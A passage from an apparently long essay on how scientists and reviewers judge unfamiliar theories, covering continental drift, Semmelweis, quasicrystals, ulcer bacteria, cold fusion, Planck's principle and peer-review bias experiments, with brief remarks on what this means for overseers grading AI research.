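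David Kitts reached a similar conclusion by another route. He argued that geologists take their basic theory from physics and use it to reconstruct the earth's history. Drift changed that history but not the physics, so in his view it was not a paradigm change in the deepest sense. Rachel Laudan replied that Kuhn never required a revolution to change basic physics, and that geologists did not always defer to other sciences. Thomas Chamberlin, for example, had attacked a theory of the earth's origin because it conflicted with his geology.

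Ruse and Oreskes disagree about whether geologists valued breadth in a theory. Oreskes says that Americans disliked drift partly because it was so ambitious and explained so much, and that people later praised plate tectonics for the same features. Ruse says geologists had always valued such breadth. Both may be right, since a community can value breadth in general and still distrust it in a theory whose evidence looks weak. That would fit Kuhn's milder view of 1977, in which scientists share values but apply them differently.

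Kuhn's stronger claim fits this case poorly. Opponents of drift understood the claim that Africa and South America had once been joined, and earthquakes and mountains were the same things to both sides. Some American standards did change, but according to Oreskes they loosened between the 1920s and the 1960s, which allowed the debate to reopen. The order was different in Kuhn's account of gravity, where physicists gave up their old standard only after working with Newton's theory for decades.

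Frankel (1978), in *The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences*, also rejected Kuhn's model, but for different reasons from Ruse's. He thought geology before the 1960s had several competing schools, including believers in a shrinking earth, in permanent continents and in drift, so there was no ruling paradigm to overthrow.

### Agreement without shared standards

In *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, Laudan and Laudan (1989) offer an explanation that doesn't require geologists to have shared standards. They argue that if all scientists used the same standards, it would be hard to see why they disagree, or why anyone would work on a new theory while it still looks worse than the old one. If standards differ, scientists with lenient standards take up a new theory early and develop it, while others hold out. They all agree once the theory dominates its rivals,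 because every standard in use then favours it.

In their account, the strictest geologists wanted a theory to make a new prediction that turned out to be right.

| What a geologist demands of a theory | 1930 | 1960 | End of 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It explains known facts that rivals explain badly | Met | Met | Met |
| Precise measurements support it | Not met | Disputed | Met |
| It makes new predictions that come true | Not met | Not met | Met |

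A geologist who made only the first demand would have accepted drift in 1930, and one who made the third would have waited until 1966. Neither had to change their standards or persuade the other. This explanation is an attractive answer to Kuhn, and it fits the timing of American geologists' conversion to drift.

Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, replies that the history of drift counts against this model. As *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* summarizes the reply, geologists could have agreed about method and still disagreed about drift, because their interpretation of the evidence depended on the theories they already held. Before the 1950s, much of the evidence also varied with the observer. Scientists then had to develop new theories before they could make sense of the magnetic data, and specialists in one field had trouble explaining their results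 to those in another. On this view, a great improvement in precision finally brought agreement.

The reaction to rock magnetism in the 1950s supports Kaiser. Many geologists ignored the results because they couldn't assess the method, not because they understood the results and wanted another kind of evidence. Eltanin 19 doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because it was both a successful prediction and an unusually clear measurement.

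Plate tectonics was also probably not the best theory by every standard in 1966. A few scientists believed that the earth was expanding, which would also produce new sea floor at the ridges and symmetrical stripes. The historian Homer Le Grand argued that they lost partly because they were few, had little authority and were inactive in the years that mattered. The philosopher Miriam Solomon thought that such biases were useful here, because perfectly impartial geologists would have taken much longer to agree. Not everyone was pleased with the speed of the change. Wyllie (1974), in *Plate tectonics, sea-floor spreading, and continental drift*, accepted the theory but warned that it had become a "ruling theory", the danger that Thomas Chamberlin's method was meant to prevent.

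### What the judges could have done differently

Geologists in 1926 could not have asked for evidence from magnetic stripes, which nobody knew existed, but they could have judged the parts of Wegener's theory separately. The evidence that the southern continents had once been joined was fairly good, but his explanation of what moved them was bad. Many critics dismissed the evidence because the explanation failed. They could also have considered drift worth working on without accepting it. The theory survived because some geologists thought it was worth working on, many of whom had travelled to several continents and seen the matching rocks themselves.

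Some of the errors had little to do with standards. *Nature* rejected Morley's idea in the same year that it published the same idea from Vine and Matthews. The submissions were not identical, but a difference in paradigm can't explain the different outcomes, because both presented the same theory to the same journal. Ordinary inconsistency, as well as outdated criteria, can lead to false rejections.

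We can't use continental drift to estimate how often experts wrongly reject new theories, because it is famous for having been right. The physicist James Trefil says that people whose ideas scientists have ignored like to compare themselves to Wegener. To judge whether the comparison means anything, we would need to know how many rejected theories deserved to be rejected. The theory that the earth is expanding was wrong, even though it too had a few determined supporters, explained the magnetic stripes and lacked a mechanism.

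## Other historical cases and how representative they are

Geologists accepted continental drift mainly because the evidence improved. In other disputes, the scientists judging the work also had to reconsider what counts as a disease, a crystal or proof of infection. In the case of cold fusion, they were right to reject the claim.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

National Geographic's *‘Wash your hands’ was once controversial medical advice* reports that doctors faulted Ignaz Semmelweis's science and logic when he argued that handwashing saved women from dying after childbirth. According to the article, historians think the doctors also resented being blamed for their patients' deaths. In the popular story, his colleagues rejected handwashing out of pride.

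Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics, one that trained doctors and one that trained midwives. Childbed fever killed about 10% of mothers in the first and little more than 3% in the second, according to Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses they dissected to the women they examined. In May 1847 he had the doctors start disinfecting their hands with a chlorine solution. The first clinic's death rate from the fever fell from more than 7% in 1840–1846 to 1.27% in 1848.

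Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translate an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal that considered these figures. It objected that epidemics of childbed fever come and go, so the fall might have had another cause. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection. It was reasonable, and the monthly figures gave it some support. In the first three months of 1847, before disinfection began, the rates were only 3.21%, 1.02% and 3.6%.

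But the critics applied a sound standard to only part of the evidence. Their objection doesn't explain why the two clinics had differed for years. Kadar and Croft also report that when the authorities once made the clinics swap wards, the deaths followed the first clinic to its new rooms. This counts against the view, held by some doctors, that an epidemic influence in the air acted only under certain local conditions.

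The philosopher K. Codell Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, finds that by the early 1860s nearly all doctors agreed that decaying matter could cause childbed fever and that washing with chlorine helped, but denied that decaying matter caused every case. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in the clinic, listed thirty possible causes, including emotional disturbances and mistakes in diet.

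Doctors at the time defined childbed fever by its symptoms and autopsy findings. Carter points out that the disease, defined this way, included several disorders with no common cause, so Semmelweis's claim was false. It could be true only if doctors defined the disease by its cause, which became the usual practice later in the century. This is close to Kuhn's taxonomic incommensurability, since the two sides used one name for different sets of cases, though they could still agree about dirty hands.

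Semmelweis also wrongly dismissed the idea that microscopic parasites caused the fever, which Braun took seriously. In the 1860s Braun's assistant Carl Mayrhofer found micro-organisms in discharges from more than a hundred victims. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (Tulodziecki, 2013) argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for, which would make the rejection of his theory less puzzling. Kadar and Croft dispute this account of his theory's history, but their own explanation also makes his critics look more reasonable than the legend does.

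Joseph Späth, a prominent Viennese obstetrician who had opposed Semmelweis, wrote in 1864 that every obstetrician now believed Semmelweis was right, whatever they said in public. That was an exaggeration, as Braun was never persuaded. General recognition came with germ theory around 1880, more than thirty years after Semmelweis introduced handwashing. By then both the evidence and the definition of the disease had changed.

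### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman wrote "10fold???" in his lab notebook (*Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals*, Physics Today, 2011). He had sent a beam of electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese, producing a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers believed that only a regularly repeating arrangement of atoms could produce sharp spots, and no such arrangement can have tenfold symmetry.

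The second belief is a theorem. Suppose a repeating pattern looks the same after a turn through an angle *θ*. Take two neighbouring points of the pattern, A and B, a distance *a* apart. Turn B about A through *θ*, and turn A about B through *θ* in the opposite direction. The two new points must also belong to the pattern. They lie on a line parallel to AB, and the distance between them is

*a*(1 − 2 cos *θ*).

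Points along that line repeat at intervals of *a*, so this distance must be a whole multiple of *a*, which means 2 cos *θ* must be a whole number. That allows turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees. It rules out a tenth of a turn, or 36 degrees, because 2 cos *θ* is then about 1.618.

The theorem was right but didn't apply, because the other belief was wrong. Mathematicians already knew of tilings, named after Roger Penrose, that are orderly but never repeat exactly. According to IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, one of these had been found to give tenfold symmetry, and the physicists Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine connected it with Shechtman's alloy. The number 1.618 is the golden ratio, which also turned up in the spacing of the alloy's atoms.

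Shechtman did face opposition, but he was less alone than Cision's press release *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2011* suggests when it says that he had to fight "a fierce battle against established science". Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel prizes, insisted until his death in 1994 that the alloy was a cluster of ordinary crystals grown together. But the Dutch physicists Ted Janssen and Aloysio Janner had published related work from the late 1970s, which the Swedish Academy mentioned in its background to the prize, according to FOM's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2011 for discovery of quasicrystals* (2011). Levine and Steinhardt's explanation appeared within weeks of Shechtman's paper in late 1984. Many of the remaining doubters changed their minds after 1987, when researchers grew quasicrystals large enough to study with X-rays.

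In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal. The old definition required atoms "packed in a regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern". The new one covers "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning a diffraction pattern with sharp spots.

Crystallographers had always recognised a crystal by its sharp spots. When this test conflicted with the official definition, they kept the test and changed the definition, ten years after the observation. The case is therefore a less clear example of a standard changing to suit a discovery than it looks. Pauling also accepted the spots, but he tried to explain them with repeating crystals.

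### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In 1984 Barry Marshall, a young Australian doctor, drank a culture of bacteria. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, explains that Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and took an antibiotic before any ulcer could form. The legend that he proved the experts wrong by giving himself an ulcer is therefore false.

The pathologist Robin Warren first noticed the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in 1979. In a 1982 study of 100 patients, Marshall and Warren found them in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its next meeting, but not Marshall's. Bacteriologists soon agreed that the bacteria lived in the stomach, but many gastroenterologists thought the idea that these bacteria caused ulcers was preposterous.

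They had reasons, since the accepted theory was that excess acid caused ulcers, and treatments that reduced acid healed more than 90% of them, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine. The theory's weakness was that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs.

Microbiologists had their own standard, Koch's postulates. The microbe must be constantly present in the diseased tissue, researchers must grow it in pure culture, and the culture must then produce the disease in a new host. Marshall met the last condition for gastritis, but by 1995 nobody had met it for ulcers, and most infected people never get an ulcer. That year one critic, John Graham, argued that medical authorities should therefore not be recommending treatment against the bacteria.

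Evidence that killing the bacteria cured ulcers convinced most doctors. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes a trial that Marshall and colleagues ran from 1985 to 1987. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who didn't. Sceptics suggested that bismuth, one of the drugs used, might heal ulcers in some other way. Austrian researchers then left it out and found that ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid reducer, but in 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

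Thagard argues that Koch's last condition is persuasive because it involves doing something to the suspected cause and seeing the disease respond. Curing a disease by removing the microbe does this too, but antibiotics did not exist in Koch's time. Koch had blamed a bacterium for cholera without being able to pass the disease to an animal. So doctors who accepted the cure as evidence served the rule's purpose without following it literally. Acceptance took about eleven years, much of it taken up by trials that had to follow patients for a year or more to see whether their ulcers returned.

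### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at roughly room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water so that its deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, collected inside a palladium rod. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce.

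Physicists objected that when deuterium fuses in the known ways, each watt of heat comes with about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the jar for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health and had reported many millions of times fewer neutrons. They replied that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process.

Kuhn's argument applies well to this exchange. The physicists used accepted nuclear physics to judge a claim that this physics was incomplete. If that had been their only objection, it would have looked rather like the case against Wegener's moving continents.

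But both sides also accepted that other laboratories should be able to produce the heat. Groups at Caltech, MIT and Harwell in Britain tried within weeks and failed. Supporters answered that the failed attempts hadn't packed enough deuterium into the metal. That excuse can be repeated indefinitely, but it might have been true. A panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive in November 1989, and a second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported no sign of fusion heat after several years of work, in which it had tried hard to pack in more deuterium.

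The main verdict on cold fusion took about eight months, and neither it nor the standards behind it have changed. In 1989 a judge would have found cold fusion and the bacterial theory of ulcers similar in one respect, since each contradicted something the experts thought they knew. But when other groups repeated the experiments with better controls, the ulcer results held up, while the excess heat reported in cold fusion experiments did not.

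### Why the famous cases don't give an error rate

Judges can find it very hard to tell a neglected discoverer from a crank at the time. Science-Based Medicine describes John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who decided in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. In 1967 he proposed a trial on 100 patients, half on his pill and half on standard treatment, but the authorities refused. He never identified the bacteria, and he died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's work.

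The blog compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with pancreatic enzymes. Gonzalez also relied on selected cases and testimonials, had trouble with regulators, and asked for a proper trial. When the trial was run, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his treatment lived about four months on average, compared with fourteen months for those who chose chemotherapy.

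People remember Lykoudis, if at all, because he was probably right. Nobody has written biographies of most of the outsiders who were wrong. Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong* (2015) says that scientists who challenge conventional wisdom are usually mistaken, but gives no figures. A list of vindicated outsiders can't show how often challengers are mistaken, as an invented example makes clear.

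Suppose scientists in one field make 1,000 radical proposals, of which 10 are right. Judges reject 90% of the right ones and 99% of the wrong ones. In a second field, 90 of the 1,000 proposals are right, and judges reject 10% of the right ones and 99% of the wrong ones.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals rejected | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 980 of 990 | 901 of 910 |
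| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 9 of about 990 (0.9%) | 9 of 910 (1%) |
| Share of accepted proposals that are right | 1 of 11 (9%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |

In both fields, judges reject nine radical proposals that are right, and 99% of their rejections are correct. Yet those nine are nearly all of the good proposals in the first field and only a small share of them in the second. A complete record of rejections would not reveal this difference. A historian would also have to count the good radical proposals that judges accepted, which make less interesting stories.

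The list of vindicated outsiders also omits an unknown number of people who were right but whose ideas nobody later revived. If Marshall and Warren had thrown out their bacterial cultures after two days, as the laboratory usually did, Lykoudis might still count as a crank.

### Testing Kuhn's claims on many cases

Kuhn and his contemporaries mostly used history to illustrate their theories of science. Donovan, Laudan and Laudan (1988), in *Scrutinizing Science*, tried to use it to test such theories. The editors broke the theories of Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and others into separate claims, and reworded the claims in more or less neutral language to compare them. Contributors then checked some of the claims against episodes in the history of the physical sciences.

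These episodes supported Kuhn's central claim that scientists work within large frameworks of shared assumptions, and they showed that the frameworks mattered. They counted against his claim that scientists can mostly ignore anomalies. They also counted against the view, championed by Lakatos, that successful new predictions are especially important in judging a theory.

Henry Frankel's chapter on continental drift tested claims about what makes scientists prefer a theory. He suggested that solving a problem that a rival theory cannot solve helps to win over opponents and the undecided, while solving one that earlier versions of the same theory could not solve mainly reassures its supporters. He found many cases in which scientists disposed of evidence against their theory, usually by arguing that their rivals' data were unreliable. He found few cases in which a theory solved a problem it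 had not been designed to solve.

Such counts can understate the importance of rare kinds of evidence. New predictions were rare in the continental drift debate, but the ones about magnetic stripes and earthquakes in 1966 seem to have done more to end it than decades of argument about fossils.

Critics found broader faults. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, notes that the book covers only the physical sciences and has only one author per case, so nobody with a different view checked the interpretation. Perry also cites the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who thought that the most useful scientific methods nearly always depend on the subject and the situation. If so, general claims are the wrong thing to test. Other critics complained that the reworded claims were so loosely connected to the original theories that refuting one was only weak evidence against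 Kuhn's theory.

None of the reworded claims settles whether incommensurability makes new work harder to judge. Hull (1992), in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, was surprised that nobody had systematically checked whether scientists misunderstand each other more often across paradigms than within them. In his own research, which he called semi-systematic, he found confusion about as common within paradigms as across them.

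Hull also cites a nineteenth-century dispute about the age of the earth. Darwin thought erosion of a single layer of rock had taken 250 million years, while physicists who followed Lord Kelvin thought the whole planet was at most about 100 million years old. Their methods and model solutions were very different, and perhaps they meant slightly different things by "age", but they plainly contradicted each other. Hull adds that a single case like this can in principle refute a universal claim but can never confirm one.

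*Scrutinizing Science* also has the selection problem, because its contributors studied important episodes, and an episode usually becomes important because something came of it. Estimating how often judges err requires a set of proposals chosen before anyone knows which are right. Historians can rarely assemble such a set, but an overseer of AI research could pick some of the rejected outputs at random and pay for a thorough check of each. Lykoudis asked the Greek government to do roughly this.

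## Statistics on who accepts new theories and when

Researchers can also use history by taking one theory that won and counting who accepted it and when. They are usually testing a remark from the physicist Max Planck's autobiography, that a new scientific truth wins less because its opponents change their minds than because they die and younger people learn it from the start. This is called Planck's principle, and people often quote the economist Paul Samuelson's shorter version, that science progresses one funeral at a time.

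Kuhn quoted Planck and a similar remark by Darwin in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn thought that most scientists can be won over, though some, especially older and more experienced ones, may hold out indefinitely. Sobchuk and Beheim point out in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) that, like many scholars, Kuhn relied on anecdotes for this claim.

If training fixed a scientist's standards for life, we would expect older scientists to accept new theories less often than younger ones, which is Planck's principle. An overseer whose standards were out of date also could not learn better ones, so someone trained on the new work would have to take over.

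If only newcomers to a field accept a new theory, change should be slow. When careers last forty years and start at a steady rate, a field replaces 2.5% of its members each year, so even a theory that every newcomer accepted would need twenty years to reach a majority.

Physicists accepted Planck's own early work on heat faster than that. Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, estimated from Planck's account that it took little more than ten years from his first failure to interest them in it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

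### Evolution, oxygen and moving continents

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory after 1859. They tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists up to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal. Among the scientists who accepted evolution in that decade, the older ones did so as quickly as the younger ones. But the small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, so the journal's summary that age had no influence is a little too strong. Most of the sample changed their minds well within a career, which means deaths can't explain much of the shift.

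The switch from phlogiston to oxygen fits Planck's claim better, but only in its later stages. Messeri describes a study by McCann of chemistry papers written between 1760 and 1795, in which younger authors were more likely to use Lavoisier's theory. The earliest converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead only after 1785, when the theory was already prevailing. McCann also argued that British chemists of all ages accepted oxygen more slowly because the British community was aging. If so, a young chemist's verdict depended partly on the age of the chemists around them, not just on their own training.

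Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and recorded the year in which each one's publications switched from assuming fixed continents to assuming moving ones. Scientists who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't, and for those who switched in 1964 the gap was 23 years. The gap narrowed and then reversed only after opinion began to shift in 1966.

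This is the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts for the early stages, when judging the theory was hardest. Messeri argues that backing an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists are better able to take that risk. Once a theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists take it up faster. However, the early averages come from very few people, and Harry Hess and J. Tuzo Wilson, two prominent early supporters, were well into their fifties. A handful of scientists like them could produce much of the gap.

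An earlier generation of geologists showed a different pattern. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes a 1986 study in which the sociologist John Stewart compared geologists' backgrounds with their opinions on continental drift up to the 1950s. Geologists who had published more before taking a position were more hostile to drift. Those who knew the rocks of the southern hemisphere tended to support it, as did scientists trained outside the earth sciences.

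Stewart's and Messeri's results seem to conflict because people late in their careers have usually published more. The evidence changed between the periods they studied, which may explain the difference. A geologist who knew the evidence better than most might for that reason have opposed Wegener in 1930 and accepted sea-floor spreading in 1964.

Both studies also leave out geologists who never wrote about drift. A survey, such as the one on plate tectonics by Nitecki and colleagues (1978), can include them, but a survey taken years after the change relies on geologists' memories of it. Accepting a theory also doesn't always involve judging it. Pellegrini argues that evidence influenced geologists less than the usual story suggests, and that some supported the new theory without knowing the literature.

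### Newcomers, retirements and changed minds

Planck's remark combines two processes, since old scientists leave and new ones arrive. Sobchuk and Beheim describe the evidence for the principle as mixed, and think that studies conflict partly because some measure arrivals and others measure departures. They separate the two with a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to break down changes in a population. For a group of constant size, the change in the share of members who accept a theory is

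*e*(*N* − *A*) + *e*(*A* − *L*) + (1 − *e*)*c*,

where *e* is the fraction of members who leave and whom newcomers replace. *A* is the share of the original group that accepted the theory, *N* is the share among newcomers and *L* is the share among those who leave. The last term covers people who change their minds, with *c* as the net fraction of those remaining who convert.

Suppose 20 of 100 scientists accept a new theory. Over the next ten years, 20 scientists retire, including 2 who accept it, and 20 join, including 16 who accept it. Of the 80 who stay, 12 change their minds and accept it.

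| Source of change | Calculation | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) | 12 points |
| Retirements | 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) | 2 points |
| Changed minds | 0.8 × 0.15 | 12 points |

Acceptance rises from 20% to 46%, and the retirements Planck emphasised account for only 2 of those 26 percentage points. They contribute so little because the scientists who left were not very different from those who stayed, most of whom were also opponents.

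Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors explained more of the change in topics than authors switching topics did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. We can infer little about scientists from this, because fiction writers don't have to drop a topic in response to contrary evidence. But historians could do the same calculation for any theory if they know when its supporters adopted it.

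In biomedicine, younger researchers seem keener on new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that built on them. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The most likely were papers with a young first author, who in this field usually does the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. The involvement of experienced researchers in these papers suggests that experience doesn't mainly make people blind to new ideas. Most new ideas in biomedicine don't require anyone to give up an old theory, so a researcher can be slow to try them without rejecting them.

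### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the best-known recent test, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

Azoulay and colleagues took each paper on which one of these scientists was last author in the five years before death, and used an algorithm to find other articles with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each set of articles as a small subfield. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve such papers, and the algorithm matched 72 articles to one of them. They compared the deceased scientists' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by similar scientists who were still alive.

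After a scientist's death, former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the extra work by non-collaborators was later cited heavily.

| Long-run citation rank of papers by non-collaborators | Change in number of papers after the death |
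|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the lowest three groups were too small to distinguish from zero.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that their results lend some support to Planck, but the details fit his explanation less well. Most of the growth came from scientists who had worked in other subfields, few of whom were new to science. They addressed the subfield's usual questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers did not generally overturn what the field believed. The effect also came mostly from the deaths of younger scientists and was small when the scientist was old. If ageing scientists with outdated standards were holding their fields back, we would expect deaths of older scientists to have the larger effect.

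The study shows that one prominent scientist can affect what others work on. Azoulay and colleagues had no record of what these scientists thought of the newcomers' ideas, so the study can't show whether they misjudged them. It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained, since the newcomers wrote papers in the new subfield instead of their old ones and their total output did not rise.

### Slow recognition of unusual papers

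Citations can show how quickly a community takes up new work, without anyone having to judge who accepted it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles published in 2001 from all the sciences in a large database. They counted a paper as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A pair scored higher if the two journals were usually cited with very different sets of other journals.

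Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be among them in the first few years. Their citations came from a wider range of fields, including distant ones, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected. An overseer who rewarded an AI system for early citations or publication in well-known journals would therefore tend to undervalue this kind of work.

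It is less clear whether early readers misjudged these papers. The citation counts of novel papers also varied more, so a reader who gave one a low chance of success would often have been right. Researchers in a distant field may need years to hear of a paper and build on it, even if everyone who reads it sees its value at once. An unusual pair of journals is also a weak sign of a new framework, because a chemist who borrows a statistical method from economics may cite such a pair without changing anyone's idea of good chemistry.

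### Why scientists resist

For someone overseeing AI research, why people resist a new theory matters more than how old they are. A paid grader may have no reputation tied to an old theory and no say over journals. Resistance that comes from self-interest or power might therefore not affect grading, but an inability to see the merit of unfamiliar work would.

Stewart's finding about publications fits either explanation. Geologists who had published a lot might have been unable to see the point of drift after years of thinking in terms of fixed continents. Or they might have been protecting their own work, which is how Stewart interpreted the finding. Perhaps they knew more of the objections to drift, many of which were good. Stewart accepted that the numbers allow several interpretations.

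Messeri's result suggests that self-interest can also lead people to hide what they think. If young geologists kept quiet about drift because they needed jobs, their publications show when it became safe to support the theory, which may be years after they were persuaded. Joseph Späth made a similar claim about the obstetricians who publicly rejected Semmelweis.

Azoulay and colleagues directly tested whether leading scientists keep rivals out by controlling money and journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists sat on the panels that assess grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and three edited journals, which is too few to explain the results. Their collaborators may have mattered more. After the death of one of the most cited scientists, outsiders published 14% more if few of that scientist's collaborators had sat on those panels, but there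 was no detectable growth if many had. Azoulay and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. They think outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure, which could happen without anyone rejecting their work.

Reasonable caution is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the studies of evolution, oxygen and plate tectonics all concern theories that turned out to be largely right, so everyone who waited looks slow. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* notes that conservatism in peer review can prevent errors as well as impede progress. Suppose older scientists are slower to accept any new theory, true or false. They would look like worse judges in a study of Darwin's theory and better ones in a study of cold fusion. We would need their verdicts on both true and false theories to tell whether they are worse judges or just stricter ones.

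Historical records seldom show how the same people judged both sound and unsound work. An experimenter can find out by giving reviewers both kinds, some of it in an unfamiliar framework, and keeping their verdicts private so that nobody's career depends on them.

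## Experiments on how reviewers judge unfamiliar work

A reviewer may mark down a paper because they dislike its conclusion, distrust anything very new, or lack the concepts to follow it. Experimenters have learned a fair amount about the first two reasons but very little about the third.

### Conclusions that reviewers dislike

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers to assess a report of a fictitious experiment. All were guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. In the report, researchers gave preschool children toys for solving puzzles, then stopped the rewards and checked weeks later how much puzzle-solving the children still did. Some psychologists claimed that rewards destroy a child's own interest in an activity, but almost all behaviourists denied this.

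All the reviewers received the same introduction and methods. One group read that the rewarded children did best at the end, a result that fit behaviourist views. Another group saw the same graph with the labels swapped, so that the rewarded children did worst. A third group saw no results. Each group returned 12 to 14 reviews.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
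|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

On the last line, 4 means accepting the paper with minor revisions and 2 means major revisions. Two other groups read a version with ambiguous results and mostly wanted to reject it, whichever side its discussion took.

Because of a typing error, the report described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who read the unwelcome results, 71% noticed, compared with 25% of those who read the welcome ones. Reviewers can reasonably look harder at the methods when a result surprises them, and here the extra scrutiny helped them find a real mistake. But most of the reviewers who liked the result missed it, so strong opinions can lead to false acceptances as well as false rejections.

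Mahoney also reported that the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Their ratings of the methods had an agreement coefficient of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had predicted 0.69. This comparison is unfair because the coefficient measures whether judges agree on which papers are better, and all these papers had the same methods section. It would have been close to zero however well the reviewers agreed. The spread of the ratings is better evidence of disagreement. Among reviewers who read the same unwelcome version, ratings of the methods had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on a six-point range.

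Mahoney inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for, and the groups were small. Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, and they found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower. This looks like a general preference for positive findings rather than loyalty to a theory, but it affected the reviewers' view of the methods in the same way.

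In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow varied the treatment instead of the result. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that they wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one treatment was conventional and the other wasn't. According to Times Higher Education, the trial was fictitious but methodologically sound, and the experiment seemed at first reading to support complaints of prejudice against alternative medicine.

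Green, in a letter titled *Biased Reviewers?*, asked whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work. This is a good objection, because a reviewer could fairly believe one report and doubt the other while agreeing that the methods were equally good. Suppose a trial is 16 times as likely to favour a treatment that works as one that doesn't. After a favourable trial, a reviewer who had given the conventional treatment an even chance of working should be 94% confident in it. If the same reviewer had given the unconventional treatment a 1% chance, they should be only 14% confident. To detect prejudice, an experimenter therefore has to ask about the methods separately, as Mahoney did.

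These reviewers all understood what they read. A behaviourist, for example, knew what it would mean for rewards to reduce a child's interest in puzzles. Mahoney suggested having reviewers judge a study's relevance and methods before they see its results, and some journals now do this, calling it Registered Reports. This should help when reviewers dislike a study's conclusions, but it won't help when they find its methods strange.

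### Close and distant reviewers

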